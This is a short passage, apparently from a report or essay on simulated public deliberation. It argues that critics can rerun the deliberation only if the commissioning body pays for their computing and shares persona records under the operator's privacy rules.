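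The body that commissions the deliberation could probably afford the shorter version of this protocol, but a university team or a farmers' union could not. The body's critics will be able to rerun the deliberation only if it pays for their computing and gives them the persona records under the same privacy rules that apply to the operator.
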